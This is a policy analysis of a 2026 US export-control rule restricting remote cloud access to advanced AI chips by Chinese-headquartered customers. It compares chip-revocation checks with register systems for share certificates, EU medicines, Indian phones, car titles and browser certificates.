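For years, Chinese companies could rent H100s in data centres in third countries, even though shipping the chips to China required a licence. This was possible because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an advisory opinion in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule is meant to close that route. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to BIS's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

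The rule adds section 744.24 to the EAR. This section controls the movement and use of the chips behind a cloud service but does not declare the service itself an export. Wiley concludes that it "materially narrows" BIS's old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it.

A company that wants to send chips to a data centre, or an operator that wants to take on a new customer, has to work through five questions:

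1. **Is the item covered?** The control applies to advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, and related software and technology. Morrison Foerster notes that there is no exemption for foreign-made servers with only a small share of American content, which the EAR often allows for other goods.
2. **Is the customer restricted?** A customer is restricted if it, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. China is one of these countries, and for this purpose it includes Hong Kong. Indirect access counts too, so renting through an intermediary does not avoid the rule.
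3. **How much computing power will the customer get?** The control applies above 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" (TPP), in one data centre or across several linked ones.
4. **What is the computing for?** Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that an online shop or social network shows each user, are exempt.
5. **Does the party know?** The licence requirement depends on "knowledge", which in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability.

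A licence is required if the chips are covered, the party knows that a restricted customer will get more than the threshold, and the exemption does not apply. BIS will decide applications case by case.

The control also applies when the use of a chip changes. Suppose an operator in Oslo lawfully imports 1,000 H100s to serve a Norwegian bank, and two years later wants to rent them to an AI company from Shanghai. The operator needs a licence for the new use, even though the chips stay where they are. It would need one even if it had bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

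### How many chips is 12 million?

TPP is a measure of a chip's maximum speed. It is the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. At its fastest, the server version of the H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

The 758th H100 therefore takes a customer over the threshold. The chips usually come in servers of eight, so in practice the 95th server needs a licence. NVIDIA also advertises a speed about twice as high, which the chip reaches only when it can skip certain zeros in the data. That figure does not count under the EAR, and an operator who used it by mistake would set the limit at about half the correct number of chips.

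| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100, plug-in card | about 12,100 | 992 |
| H100 or H200, server version | about 15,830 | 758 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 334 |

Ninety-five H100 servers draw a little under 1 megawatt at full load, about a tenth of the 10 megawatts at which BIS's May 2025 guidance calls for extra scrutiny of a data centre. A site too small for extra scrutiny under that guidance could therefore still need a licence under this rule. If 758 H100s trained a model for 90 days at 40 per cent of their top 16-bit speed, they would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations, around a tenth of outside estimates of the computation used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

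TPP measures speed, so it takes no account of how long a customer uses the chips. Read literally, the threshold would apply to a Chinese company that rented 2,000 H100s for an afternoon but not to one that rented 700 for three years, although the second would do far more computing.

The rule treats data centres as linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading one customer over two connected buildings. But a customer could perhaps rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected operators, for a total of 3,500. No operator would exceed the limit or have any obvious way of learning about the other four rentals.

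BIS's summary also doesn't make clear whether operators should count restricted customers separately or together. It refers to computing power for "an entity", which suggests a separate count for each, whereas Morrison Foerster describe an aggregate supplied to "companies". The difference matters to an operator with two unrelated Chinese customers that rent 400 H100s each, because together they use about 12.7 million TPP. A cautious operator would count the two together. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves restricted customers from the rest. It also identifies the threshold and the method of adding up sites as subjects for public comments, which BIS will accept until 19 January 2027.

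### The deadline for existing customers

Some data centres were already providing this much computing power to restricted companies when BIS published the rule. To continue, they must obtain a licence within 90 days of 19 November, by 17 February 2027. Applying by then is apparently not enough, so an operator that applies promptly could still miss the deadline if BIS is slow. BIS states the exemption for recommender systems immediately after it sets out this deadline, which suggests that an operator whose Chinese customers only run recommenders does not need to apply.

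An operator that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions". This wording is vaguer than the usual language of violations and penalties. It seems to mean that BIS could restrict the operator's supply of new chips. It is less clear whether BIS could also fine the operator for continuing to serve an old customer with chips the operator already has.

Morrison Foerster is more critical of BIS's statements in the rule about the legal status of earlier deployments that gave restricted companies remote access, calling them "significant but contestable". Operators have an obvious reply, because BIS said in opinions in 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export. The dispute could also affect buyers of used chips. If BIS successfully treated an earlier deployment as an export violation, General Prohibition Ten might apply to anyone who later bought the chips knowing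 of the violation, even if nobody had smuggled them. This is an inference, and BIS is not known to have brought such a case.

### What is "robust due diligence"?

BIS says that data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters "are required to perform robust due diligence on their customers". They must check for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the restricted countries. The rule's summary does not list documents to collect or databases to search.

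A data centre is supposed to check more of a customer's ownership than the licence requirement covers. Suppose a company in Singapore has a Singaporean parent, and a Chinese investment fund holds 20 per cent of its shares. Renting the company 1,000 H100s would not by itself require a licence under section 744.24, because neither the company nor its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The data centre is still supposed to find out about the fund. It could then ask whether the fund controls the company in practice, or whether the company is renting the chips for someone else.

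An operator would probably need to ask each large customer where it and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, who owns and controls it, how many chips it wants, what it will run on them and whether it will resell access. Resale matters because a reseller can hide the final user. The exemption for recommenders is hard to check because they run on the same chips as language models, and an operator that respects its customers' privacy may have little besides the customer's word to tell it which one is running.

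It is also uncertain whether skipping the diligence is itself a violation. The word "required" suggests that it is. But BIS describes the diligence as "part of complying with this new control", and the control applies only to those with knowledge. The better reading may therefore be that an operator who skips the diligence has not committed a violation if all its customers turn out to be unrestricted. Even on that reading, an operator could no longer safely take a customer's word about its ownership, and BIS could cite a failure to inquire as evidence of wilful avoidance.

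On 17 November, Morales (2026) reported in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* that NVIDIA had told customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients.

### A check on customers, not on chips

Suppose an operator in Johor has three large tenants and 1,600 H100s in two linked buildings. A Singaporean games company whose ultimate parent is in Shenzhen rents 500 chips. A Chinese online retailer rents 600 to recommend products. An Indonesian bank rents 300.

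The operator checks who owns the games company and concludes that it is restricted. Its 500 chips total about 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold. The retailer is also restricted, but its recommender is exempt. The bank is not restricted. The operator therefore needs no licence under section 744.24 to serve any of them, though it may have needed one to bring the chips into Malaysia.

A year later the retailer starts training a language model on its 600 chips, so the exemption no longer covers them. If the operator has to count both Chinese tenants together, their total is now 1,100 chips, or about 17.4 million TPP, and the operator needs a licence. If it may count them separately, the retailer's 9.5 million TPP is still under the limit. An operator that asked about use only at sign-up would miss the change.

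The operator never looks up a serial number or a certificate in this process. Its answers to the five questions would be the same even if a register listed all 1,600 chips as diverted. General Prohibition Ten would forbid the operator to use the chips if it knew that someone had exported them illegally, but the new rule does not require it to find out. An operator with fully documented chips still needs a licence if it rents too many of them to the wrong company.

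BIS's January 2026 rule on selling certain chips to China makes recipients screen their remote users, but it does not require a test of every chip either. According to the law firm Pillsbury, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the product but may test a representative sample from each batch. A revocation check would have to cover every chip, because one chip's status reveals little about another's unless the same person diverted both.

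Checking customers and checking chips address different problems. There is a reasonable case for concentrating on customers, because a restricted company that rents chips does not need to smuggle any. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" around controls on physical exports, and checking chips would not stop a Chinese company from renting lawfully exported ones. But checking customers does not help to find smuggled hardware. The customer check might even be easiest to pass for an operator that runs smuggled chips only for its own use, because it has no customers to investigate, provided that neither it nor its parent is from a restricted country.

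### Earlier attempts to regulate cloud customers

In January 2024, before the November rule, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American providers of "infrastructure as a service" (companies that rent out computing power, storage and networks) to run customer identification programmes, much as banks do. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a provider would have had to collect details such as its name, address, means of payment, contact information and internet addresses, and verify its identity. Providers would also have had to make their foreign resellers do the same, and to report foreign customers training large AI models that could assist in cyberattacks.

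The proposal rested on two executive orders. President Trump signed the first, on customer identification, in January 2021. President Biden signed the second, which added the reports on AI training, in October 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed much of the basis for the reports but not for the identification programme. In December 2024, The Asia Group wrote in *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) that Commerce might still update the proposal by the end of that year. Commerce does not appear to have issued a final version since, so cloud companies have no duty to follow it.

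On 13 May 2025, alongside its guidance on diversion, BIS issued a policy statement on training AI models. It warned that suppliers may need a licence to provide advanced chips to a foreign cloud company if they know the company will use them to train models for parties headquartered in China or another restricted country, and that the models will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A cloud company may also need a licence to use chips it already has for such training, as may Americans who support it.

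The statement explained how existing controls could apply, without creating a new one. BIS does not appear to have withdrawn it, and it may still matter for customers below the new threshold because it sets no minimum number of chips. Above the threshold, the November rule is much easier for BIS to use. To show that a licence was needed, BIS has to prove what the operator knew about the customer's headquarters and the amount of computing power, but no longer has to prove anything about weapons or spies.

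The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 also placed limited restrictions on cloud access. BIS never enforced it, and the November rule formally rescinds it.

Congress has tried to address the underlying question of whether BIS has any power over remote access. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS express authority to regulate foreign persons' access, over the internet or through a cloud service, to items subject to the EAR. A 2024 version passed the House but stalled in the Senate, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). The House passed a revised bill on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists two Republican and two Democratic sponsors for the Senate version, S. 3519. The Senate does not appear to have passed it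 by 6 December 2026.

The bill would matter even though the November rule is already in force. The rule applies only when somebody exports, reexports or transfers a chip, so it apparently does not cover a data centre in Virginia that rents chips to a Chinese company, because those chips have never left the United States. The bill would let BIS regulate that service. A statute would also make the November rule harder to challenge. NVIDIA supports legislation to authorise the rule, which suggests that its lawyers see some doubt about BIS's present powers, though the company may just want to show Congress that it is cooperating.

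Industry groups and some foreign governments object to giving BIS such broad power over a service that crosses borders. The Carnegie Endowment argues that the success of cloud controls will depend partly on their scope and on how robust the enforcement technology is. The Institute for Security and Technology expects that carrying out the Act would require more "know your customer" checks. These accounts do not suggest that the bill would make operators check their chips.

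### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence requirement

On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, which it describes as a secure tool for verifying "the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". The company introduced the tool in 2025, and it now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. NVIDIA will also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

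Fleet Intelligence, which is free and open source, began as a tool for managing data centres. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, cites a May blog post in which NVIDIA promoted it for viewing all of a company's GPUs worldwide in one place, monitoring their health, and checking their integrity cryptographically. The system assesses location using data from the servers and the time messages take to travel, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

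The tool is a limited check on smuggling. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's estimate that timing can place a chip to within about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not a data centre in Johor Bahru from one across the strait in Singapore, so the tool could miss an illegal sale to a neighbouring country. Location also doesn't show who is renting the chip, which is what the remote-access rule is about.

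According to the same article, the tool's signed attestations work only on NVIDIA's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The H100 is from an earlier generation. NVIDIA's separate attestation service can verify an H100's identity, but Fleet Intelligence may have to rely on weaker evidence, such as reports from the server's software. If so, the requirement would be least reliable for the older chips that make up much of the used market.

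NVIDIA's description of the requirement does not mention revocation. But if Fleet Intelligence follows the company's usual attestation procedure, every neocloud with newer chips will be running a status check, perhaps without thinking of it as one. These operators will then find it harder to claim they did not know a chip had been revoked.

### Who can enforce it?

NVIDIA has not announced when neoclouds must comply, which chips the requirement covers or what will happen to neoclouds that refuse. The best clue to the penalty is a report, relayed by Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, that cloud providers must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official NVIDIA partners. Losing that status could hurt a company that depends on getting new chips early. Voltgrid News goes further and calls the tool a condition of buying, in which case NVIDIA would stop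 selling to companies that refuse.

These are commercial sanctions, and only NVIDIA can impose them. If the requirement is in a contract, NVIDIA could also sue an operator that broke it, but might struggle to prove its losses. BIS could not fine the operator merely for uninstalling the software. A tenant that later discovered its rented chips were smuggled could not normally enforce NVIDIA's contract with the operator, though it might have a claim under its own contract.

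NVIDIA can also waive or rewrite the requirement, which it could not do with a regulation. It has a reason to be lenient, since refusing to supply a large neocloud means losing the sale. At present it also has strong reasons to be strict, because its former customer Megaspeed is under federal investigation and Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act. A legal duty would remain until repealed, even if those pressures faded.

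The requirement also depends on a business relationship. A neocloud that buys servers from NVIDIA or an authorised partner wants to keep buying them, so it will probably comply. An operator that bought 512 used H100s from a reseller in Dubai may have no agreement with NVIDIA beyond the driver licence. Smuggled chips are more likely to be in the second company's data centre. A regulation could cover both companies, at least formally.

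BIS could turn the commercial requirement into a legal one without writing a new rule. Breaking a condition of an export licence violates the EAR, so if BIS made using Fleet Intelligence a condition of a licence to send chips to Malaysia, the licence holder could face penalties for failing to meet it. Some in the trade already hope the tool will help with licences. Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois server company with a regional office in Malaysia, complained to Martin that honest customers there now face "an entirely new layer of compliance". But he said that if promising to use Fleet Intelligence would help them get approval for GPUs, "by all means, we're going to do it".

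## Which other trades must check a register before selling or using an item?

Several trades must already check a register. American banks and brokers must look up paper share certificates, European pharmacies must scan most packs of prescription medicine, and Indian dealers must check used phones. American states must check a car's title record before they issue a new title to someone who bought the car in another state. Web browsers are a useful comparison because checking whether an issuer has revoked a website's certificate is technically almost the same as checking the status of an H100. No law requires browsers to do this, and for years most of them did it badly or not at all.

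### Stolen share certificates

A stolen share certificate looks the same as a legitimate one, and usually only its number identifies it as stolen. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, therefore has a Lost and Stolen Securities Program, with a database of certificates reported missing, lost, stolen or counterfeit. SEC Rule 17f-1, in eCFR's *Requirements for reporting and inquiry*, requires brokers, dealers, stock exchanges, clearing agencies, transfer agents (which keep companies' shareholder records) and most banks to check it.

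An institution must inquire by the end of the fifth business day after it receives a certificate, or before it sells the certificate, uses it as collateral or sends it to another institution covered by the rule, whichever comes first. If a stranger brings a broker a certificate for $80,000 of shares on a Monday, the broker has until the following Monday to inquire, but to sell the shares on Wednesday it must inquire before the sale.

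No inquiry is necessary if the certificate:

- comes directly from the issuer when it is first issued;
- comes from another institution covered by the rule, or from a Federal Reserve Bank;
- comes from an existing customer, and is either in that customer's name or one that the institution's own records show it sold to them;
- is part of a transaction worth $10,000 or less;
- comes from an affiliated office that receives and delivers certificates for the institution.

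Transfer agents that compare every transaction with their own shareholder lists and a current list of blocked transfers are also exempt. Most of these exemptions let an institution rely on a certificate's source instead of looking it up. A certificate from another bank needs no check because that bank should already have checked it. This avoids many duplicate inquiries, but one bank's mistake can spread through the rest of the system.

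Rule 17f-1 does not tell a broker what to do if the certificate turns out to be stolen, but other laws largely settle that. Under American commercial law, a buyer who knows about the theft generally cannot keep the shares if the true owner claims them, and knowingly selling stolen securities can be a federal crime. The rule also sets no penalty of its own, but the SEC can bring an enforcement case against an institution that breaks it.

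The rule has more detailed requirements for keeping the database current. An institution that discovers a theft must report it within one business day and must also tell the FBI. If a certificate is merely missing, the institution generally has two business days to find it and one more to report it. If the certificate turns up, the institution that reported the loss must report the recovery within one business day, so that recovered certificates don't stay on the list. Institutions must keep the replies to their inquiries for three years.

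According to an SEC notice, about 9,500 entities are registered in the programme. There seems to be no public figure for how many stolen certificates the inquiries catch. The programme matters less than it once did because most investors now hold shares electronically. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, explains that amendments in 1988 exempted securities without paper certificates.

The closest parallel to a revoked chip is a cancelled share certificate, which no longer represents any shares but may still look valid to a buyer. In amendments that took effect in January 2004, the SEC made clear that its rule on lost and stolen certificates also covers cancelled ones.

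### Medicine packs in Europe

The EU's check covers far more items. Since February 2019, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/161* (2016) has applied to most prescription medicines and a few others. It works as follows:

1. The manufacturer prints a square barcode on each pack, containing a product code, a serial number, the batch number and the expiry date. The chance of guessing a serial number must be below one in ten thousand. The company that holds the marketing authorisation has to ensure that the data are in the system before the pack goes on sale.
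2. A wholesaler checks packs that customers return to it. It also checks packs from other wholesalers, unless the supplier made the medicine, holds its marketing authorisation or is the holder's appointed distributor.
3. The pharmacist scans the pack when supplying it to the patient. A national database compares the code with its records and, if necessary, passes the query through a central hub to other countries' databases.
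4. If the code is active, the pharmacist decommissions it. Any later pack with the same code will fail the check.

Hospitals may do the last two steps at any time while they have the pack, provided nobody sells it between delivery and use. If the check suggests that a pack may be fake, the pharmacist must not supply it and must immediately inform the authorities. The regulation combines duties to check items, withhold suspect ones and report them, whereas Rule 17f-1 leaves the duty to withhold to other laws. EU countries set their own penalties, so the consequences for a pharmacy that never scans packs could vary by country.

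Under the regulation, a pharmacist who cannot reach the database because of a system failure may still supply the medicine, but must record the code and check it as soon as the fault is fixed. This lets patients get drugs they need immediately, but a fake may sometimes be discovered only after somebody has taken it. To keep queues short, each database must answer at least 95 per cent of queries in under 300 milliseconds, excluding internet delays. Manufacturers pay for the databases, and non-profit bodies set up by the industry run them.

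The main difficulty at first was false alerts, which about 3 per cent of all scans produced in the scheme's early phase, according to *Track & Trace*, an industry news item. Manufacturers had uploaded wrong data or none, and pharmacies had badly configured scanners or outdated software. By December 2025, the alert rate across the system was 0.08 per cent, 56 per cent lower than in January 2023, according to *EMVO and EMVS Update*, a presentation by Queirós for the organisation that coordinates the system. The rate was lower still in Finland, where Fimvo (2026), which runs the national database, reports about one alert per 10,000 checks in 2025, or roughly 45 on a typical weekday with 450,000 checks.

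These differences matter because fakes are rare. Suppose one pack in a million is fake. At a false-alert rate of 3 per cent, pharmacists would get 30,000 false alerts for every fake. At 0.08 per cent they would get 800, and at Finland's rate 100. Nearly every alert would be false even at Finland's rate, but a pharmacist who sees very few alerts is more likely to look into each one.

Queirós puts the decommissioning rate at 90.01 per cent in December 2025, which presumably means that about a tenth of packs reached patients without the final scan. More than 145,000 users had connected to the system by then. But Greece joined only in 2025 and Italy in 2026, about seven years after the rules began to apply elsewhere.

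It is also unclear how many fakes the system stops. The European Commission had to report on this within five years of the rules starting to apply. According to a summary, *Report on Trends in the Falsification of Medicines*, the Commission found that a complete and reliable assessment was not yet possible because many pharmacies were still unconnected, false alerts remained too frequent in some countries, and there was no central record of confirmed fakes. It did conclude that illegal medicines had become harder to get into the legal supply chain, so they tended to stay in the illegal one.

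In October 2023, the check exposed fake pens of the diabetes drug Ozempic at wholesalers in the EU and the UK. The pens carried batch numbers, barcodes and serial numbers copied from genuine packs. When operators scanned them, the system showed that the serial numbers were no longer active, according to the European Medicines Agency's *EMA alerts EU patients and healthcare professionals to reports of falsified Ozempic*. If a fake had been scanned while the copied number was still active, it might have passed, and the genuine pack would have raised the alert later.

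The same fakes had reached two British wholesalers through legitimate suppliers in Austria and Germany. MHRA's *Falsified Ozempic (semaglutide) pens identified at two wholesalers in the UK* (2023) confirms that none reached British patients. Buying from a legitimate supplier did not guarantee a genuine product, which is a reason for caution about exemptions like those in Rule 17f-1.

### Used phones in India

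India's rule is the closest of the four to a duty to check used chips. Every mobile phone has an International Mobile Equipment Identity (IMEI), a number that identifies the handset to the network. The Telecom Cyber Security Amendment Rules provide for a central database of IMEIs that have been tampered with or that the government has restricted. Buyers and sellers of used phones must check before the sale that the phone's IMEI isn't in the database.

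The rules came into force on 22 October 2025, the day the government notified them. The government accidentally republished them a week later and withdrew the second publication on 25 November. The Press Information Bureau's *Department of Telecommunications’ Amendment to Telecommunication Cyber Security (TCS) Rules, 2025* (2025) confirms that the original version is "in force and enforceable".

It is less certain who has to check. The government's press release refers to businesses that deal in resale or refurbished phones, while SCC Online's *Telecommunications (Telecom Cyber Security) Amendment Rules, 2025* describes a duty on anyone who buys or sells used equipment. Conventus Law's *Strengthening The Telecom Space In India* also describes the rule as covering any person engaged in a sale or purchase. Under this broader duty, a student who sold an old phone to a flatmate would need to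 pay for a lookup first.

The draft rules set a fee of ten rupees, a little over ten US cents, for each IMEI. In *The Cost of Telecom Cyber Security*, Jugiani (2025), of the consumer group CUTS International, reports that the final version instead lets the government specify the fee on its portal, and argues that the rules' open-ended fees make it hard for small firms to budget. Even a much higher fee would be small compared with the price of most phones, but it would add up for a dealer who handles thousands of cheap handsets.

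The amendment does not appear to set a specific fine for skipping the check, so any penalty would have to come from the parent statute, the Telecommunications Act of 2023. That Act makes tampering with an IMEI a separate crime.

Businesses have been slow to connect to the database. The refurbisher Grest became the first private company to connect its systems to the government's IMEI verification platform in June 2026, more than seven months after the duty began, according to *Grest partners with C-DOT to strengthen device authentication in refurbished market*. So probably few dealers, if any, made automatic checks before then, though some may have checked phones by hand. In August, the Department of Telecommunications told manufacturers and importers to keep using an older portal for their own duties, in *Use of ICDR portal under the Telecom Cyber Security Rules* (2026), which did not mention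 resale.

Thieves in India take an estimated 50,000 phones a month, and the government's anti-fraud portal has blocked more than 4.2 million devices since its launch. These available figures help explain why India wants the check, but they don't measure whether it works. Blocking is a separate measure that lets an Indian network refuse to connect a phone, making it much less useful even if a dealer sells it illegally. A revoked H100 keeps working, so a chip register would depend more heavily on people checking it.

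### Car titles in the United States

The National Motor Vehicle Title Information System (NMVTIS) is meant to stop people from hiding a car's past by moving it to another state. For example, a flooded car might get a title marked "flood" in Louisiana. If officials in another state didn't know about the flood, a fraudster could get a clean title there and sell the car at full price. NMVTIS links state title records so that officials in the second state can see the first state's entry.

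Federal law places the duty to check car titles on the states. Before issuing a title to someone who claims to have bought a car in another state, a state must run an instant title check through the National Motor Vehicle Title Information System. Federal law largely lets the state decide what to do about a bad result. Insurers, junk yards and salvage yards have a separate duty to report the vehicles they take in, and can face a civil penalty of up to $1,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation.

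Federal law does not require car dealers, private sellers or buyers to consult NMVTIS. A buyer can get a report for a few dollars, but one who doesn't may learn of a problem only when applying for a title. Since July 2012, California has required dealers to obtain an NMVTIS report before offering a used car to the public, and to put a warning on the car if the report shows that it was junk, salvage or an insurer's total loss.

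NMVTIS is mainly a register of titles and damage, and its consumer reports are not a complete theft check. A different federal provision forbids businesses that dismantle or repair cars from knowingly selling certain marked parts without first determining that nobody has reported them stolen. But that duty depends on a procedure that the attorney general must set up, and the Justice Department does not appear to be operating one.

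Even the title system took a long time to build. Congress ordered it in 1992, but the Justice Department issued the main rule only in January 2009, after consumer groups had sued for it. States then had until January 2010 to comply. In a 2001 study, the Logistics Management Institute forecast benefits of $4 billion to $11.3 billion a year if every state took part, but there seems to be no comparable measurement of how much fraud or theft the system has since prevented.

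A state title office is a convenient place to require a check because most people who want to drive a car on public roads need a title and registration. Owners of AI chips have no equivalent office to visit before they switch on a server.

### Why browsers stopped asking about revoked certificates

Websites have revocable certificates much like an H100's, but a revocation protects visitors only if their browsers detect it. For many years, browsers could check the issuer's revocation list or status service, but it was mostly up to browser makers whether they did.

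Liu and colleagues tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (2015). None of the mobile browsers checked whether certificates had been revoked, and some desktop browsers checked only certain certificates. With default settings, no desktop browser both checked every certificate and rejected those whose revocation status was unavailable.

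Browsers that did query the status service usually accepted the site if no answer came, which engineers call a soft failure. This makes the check nearly useless against a capable attacker, because someone who can direct a victim to a false website can usually block the query too.

Browser makers had practical reasons for this choice. A status service that is up 99.9 per cent of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, and a strict browser would block every site that depended on it during those hours. Strict checking could also lock guests out of hotel and airport Wi-Fi, because the login page might need a secure connection but the network blocked the status service until they had logged in. Queries were also slow. When Google announced in 2012 that Chrome would stop making most of them, its engineer Adam Langley put the median time for a successful query at about 300 milliseconds and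 the average at nearly a second. Each query also let the certificate issuer see which site somebody was visiting.

Chrome switched to a short list of important revocations that Google compiled and sent to browsers. Liu and colleagues found that the list covered only 0.35 per cent of all revocations. Websites could also mark their certificates so that browsers would reject them unless the site supplied a recent signed status, but few did.

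By 2025 much of the web was abandoning live queries about whether a certificate had been revoked. The CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate issuers and browser makers set common rules, had already required issuers to publish revocation lists and made the status services that handle live queries optional. Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer, shut down its status service on 6 August 2025. The service had received about 340 billion queries a month at its peak, so a lot of software was still sending them, though much of it would have continued without a response.

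Two measures have largely replaced these queries. In April 2025 Firefox began using CRLite by default on desktop computers. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, collects the revocations that issuers publish, compresses them and sends the result to each browser. The browser can then check a certificate on the user's computer, without waiting for a reply or revealing the site to anyone. The compressed file gives no false alarms because Mozilla can test it before release against public logs, which list nearly all valid certificates. A register of revoked chips could be compressed this way without false alarms only if somebody also had a full list of legitimate chips.

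The second measure is to make certificates expire sooner. The longest permitted lifetime fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and is due to fall to 47 days in March 2029. Let's Encrypt also offers certificates that last about six days. A stolen key to one of these soon becomes useless, even if no browser receives notice of the theft.

NVIDIA's status service for GPUs uses the same kind of live query that Let's Encrypt has given up. Live queries could still suit chips, because a data centre makes far fewer of them than a browser and can wait longer for a reply. But experience with browsers suggests that publishing a status service is not enough to get people to use it properly.

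### The five systems compared

| | Share certificates (US) | Medicines (EU) | Used phones (India) | Car titles (US) | Website certificates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who checks | Brokers, banks and other financial institutions | Pharmacies and hospitals; wholesalers for some packs | Dealers, and perhaps anyone who buys or sells | States; dealers in California | Browsers, by their makers' choice |
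| When | Within five business days, and before any sale | When supplying the patient; hospitals may check earlier | Before the sale or purchase | Before issuing a title to an out-of-state buyer | On connecting to a site |
| Register | SEC programme's database | National databases joined by a hub | Central IMEI database | NMVTIS | Formerly issuers' lists and status services; increasingly lists sent to browsers |
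| After a bad result | Rule is silent; other laws restrict the sale | Do not supply; tell the authorities | Do not buy or sell | Mostly up to the state | Browser usually blocks the site or warns the user |
| If no answer comes | Wait before selling | Supply, record the code and check later | No known exception | No general federal exception known | Usually accept the site |
| Penalty for not checking | SEC enforcement | Set by each country | No specific fine known | No clear federal fine for states | None |
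| Evidence | About 9,500 registered entities; no known catch rate | 0.08% alert rate; about 90% of packs decommissioned | First private company connected after seven months | Large forecast benefits; no known measurement since | No tested browser checked fully in 2015 |

### How far the comparison holds for chips

This evidence supports some narrower conclusions, but none of it isolates the effect of making a check compulsory. The European figures come closest to measuring a working system, but they mostly count scans and alerts, not fakes that would otherwise have reached patients.

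Checking is easier when there is only one place to ask. A European pharmacist sends one query, and a hub routes it to the right country's database. Browsers once had to use each certificate issuer's service separately, but CRLite has replaced that with one collection of revocations. The register also has to work by the time the duty begins. India's resale rule was in force for months before any private company connected to the platform, and the American duty to check car parts may never have had a working procedure.

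A check at a fixed moment, such as the pharmacist's scan or the broker's lookup before a sale, is easier to build into ordinary work, and it is easier to prove that somebody skipped it. The moment also determines how strict the rule can be when the register doesn't respond. A patient may need medicine immediately, and a browser user won't wait several hours for a page, but the sale of a used server can usually wait a day. The browsers' main reason for accepting a site without a response is therefore weak for chip sales. It is stronger for a data centre that checks its chips every day, since an outage could otherwise stop thousands of working machines.

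All four legal duties apply when an item changes hands or someone asks for a new title. None requires the owner to keep checking an item already in use. The nearest comparison for a cloud operator is the browser, which checks repeatedly during use. Browsers also have no legal duty to check, and they have the worst record of these systems.

The medicines system shows the value of reducing false alarms, but they may be less of a problem for a chip register. Suppose 100 of 10,000 used chips have been diverted, the same proportion as in the earlier example of the broker in Rotterdam. If a register lists only ten of the 100, and 0.08 per cent of the legitimate chips also raise an alert, a dealer would see ten correct alerts and about eight false ones. The share of correct alerts would be far higher than for a pharmacist. But each false alert would be much more expensive because it could hold up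 a sale worth millions of dollars, so an owner whose chip was wrongly listed would need a quick way to correct the register.

Chips are so expensive that the lookup costs little by comparison. Ten rupees is a noticeable cost on an old phone but negligible on an H100, and almost any sale of an H100 would exceed the $10,000 threshold in Rule 17f-1. But high prices also give smugglers more reason to forge papers, extract keys or bribe whoever performs the check.

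The chip trade also has far fewer participants than Europe's 145,000 pharmacies and other users, so connecting them all to one register should be easier. But with so few participants, the same companies deal with each other repeatedly. Exempting certificates from other regulated institutions makes sense among banks, but a similar exemption for established chip dealers could exempt most of the market, including a trusted dealer who had unknowingly bought smuggled servers.

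Chips differ from these other goods most in where they go. Stolen phones and cars also cross borders, and the EU regulation on medicines shows how a register's reach can end at one. Databases that serve places outside the EU may not connect to its hub, and wholesalers generally have to decommission packs before exporting them. But most of Europe's medicines are bought and used inside the system, whereas the most important buyers of smuggled chips are in China. The authorities there oppose the American controls, and a dealer has little reason to consult an American register. The Commission found that fake medicines tended to stay in the illegal supply chain once the legal one became harder to enter. A chip register could similarly keep smuggled H100s out of lawful data centres in Rotterdam or Johor without stopping the use of those in Shenzhen.

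## How would a duty to check revocation status be drafted?

Nobody appears to have published a draft law that would make the seller or buyer of an AI chip look up its revocation status. Researchers have proposed several chip registers since 2023, but nearly all the proposals would only require people to report information. A drafter could build on them, but would have to settle details they leave open, such as how recent a check must be and what a dealer should do when the register is down.

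### What researchers have proposed

The most developed legal text is a draft section for the EAR in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a June 2025 paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Owners of AI hardware would have to tell BIS about changes of owner or location that involve a foreign company or place, if the changes cover more than 100 items in three months. The report, due by the end of the month after the transfer, would give each item's serial number, the new owner's name and address, and whether the item is lost. An owner who failed to report would violate the EAR, and BIS could add that owner to the Entity List. The draft would not require the buyer or seller to look anything up before a sale.

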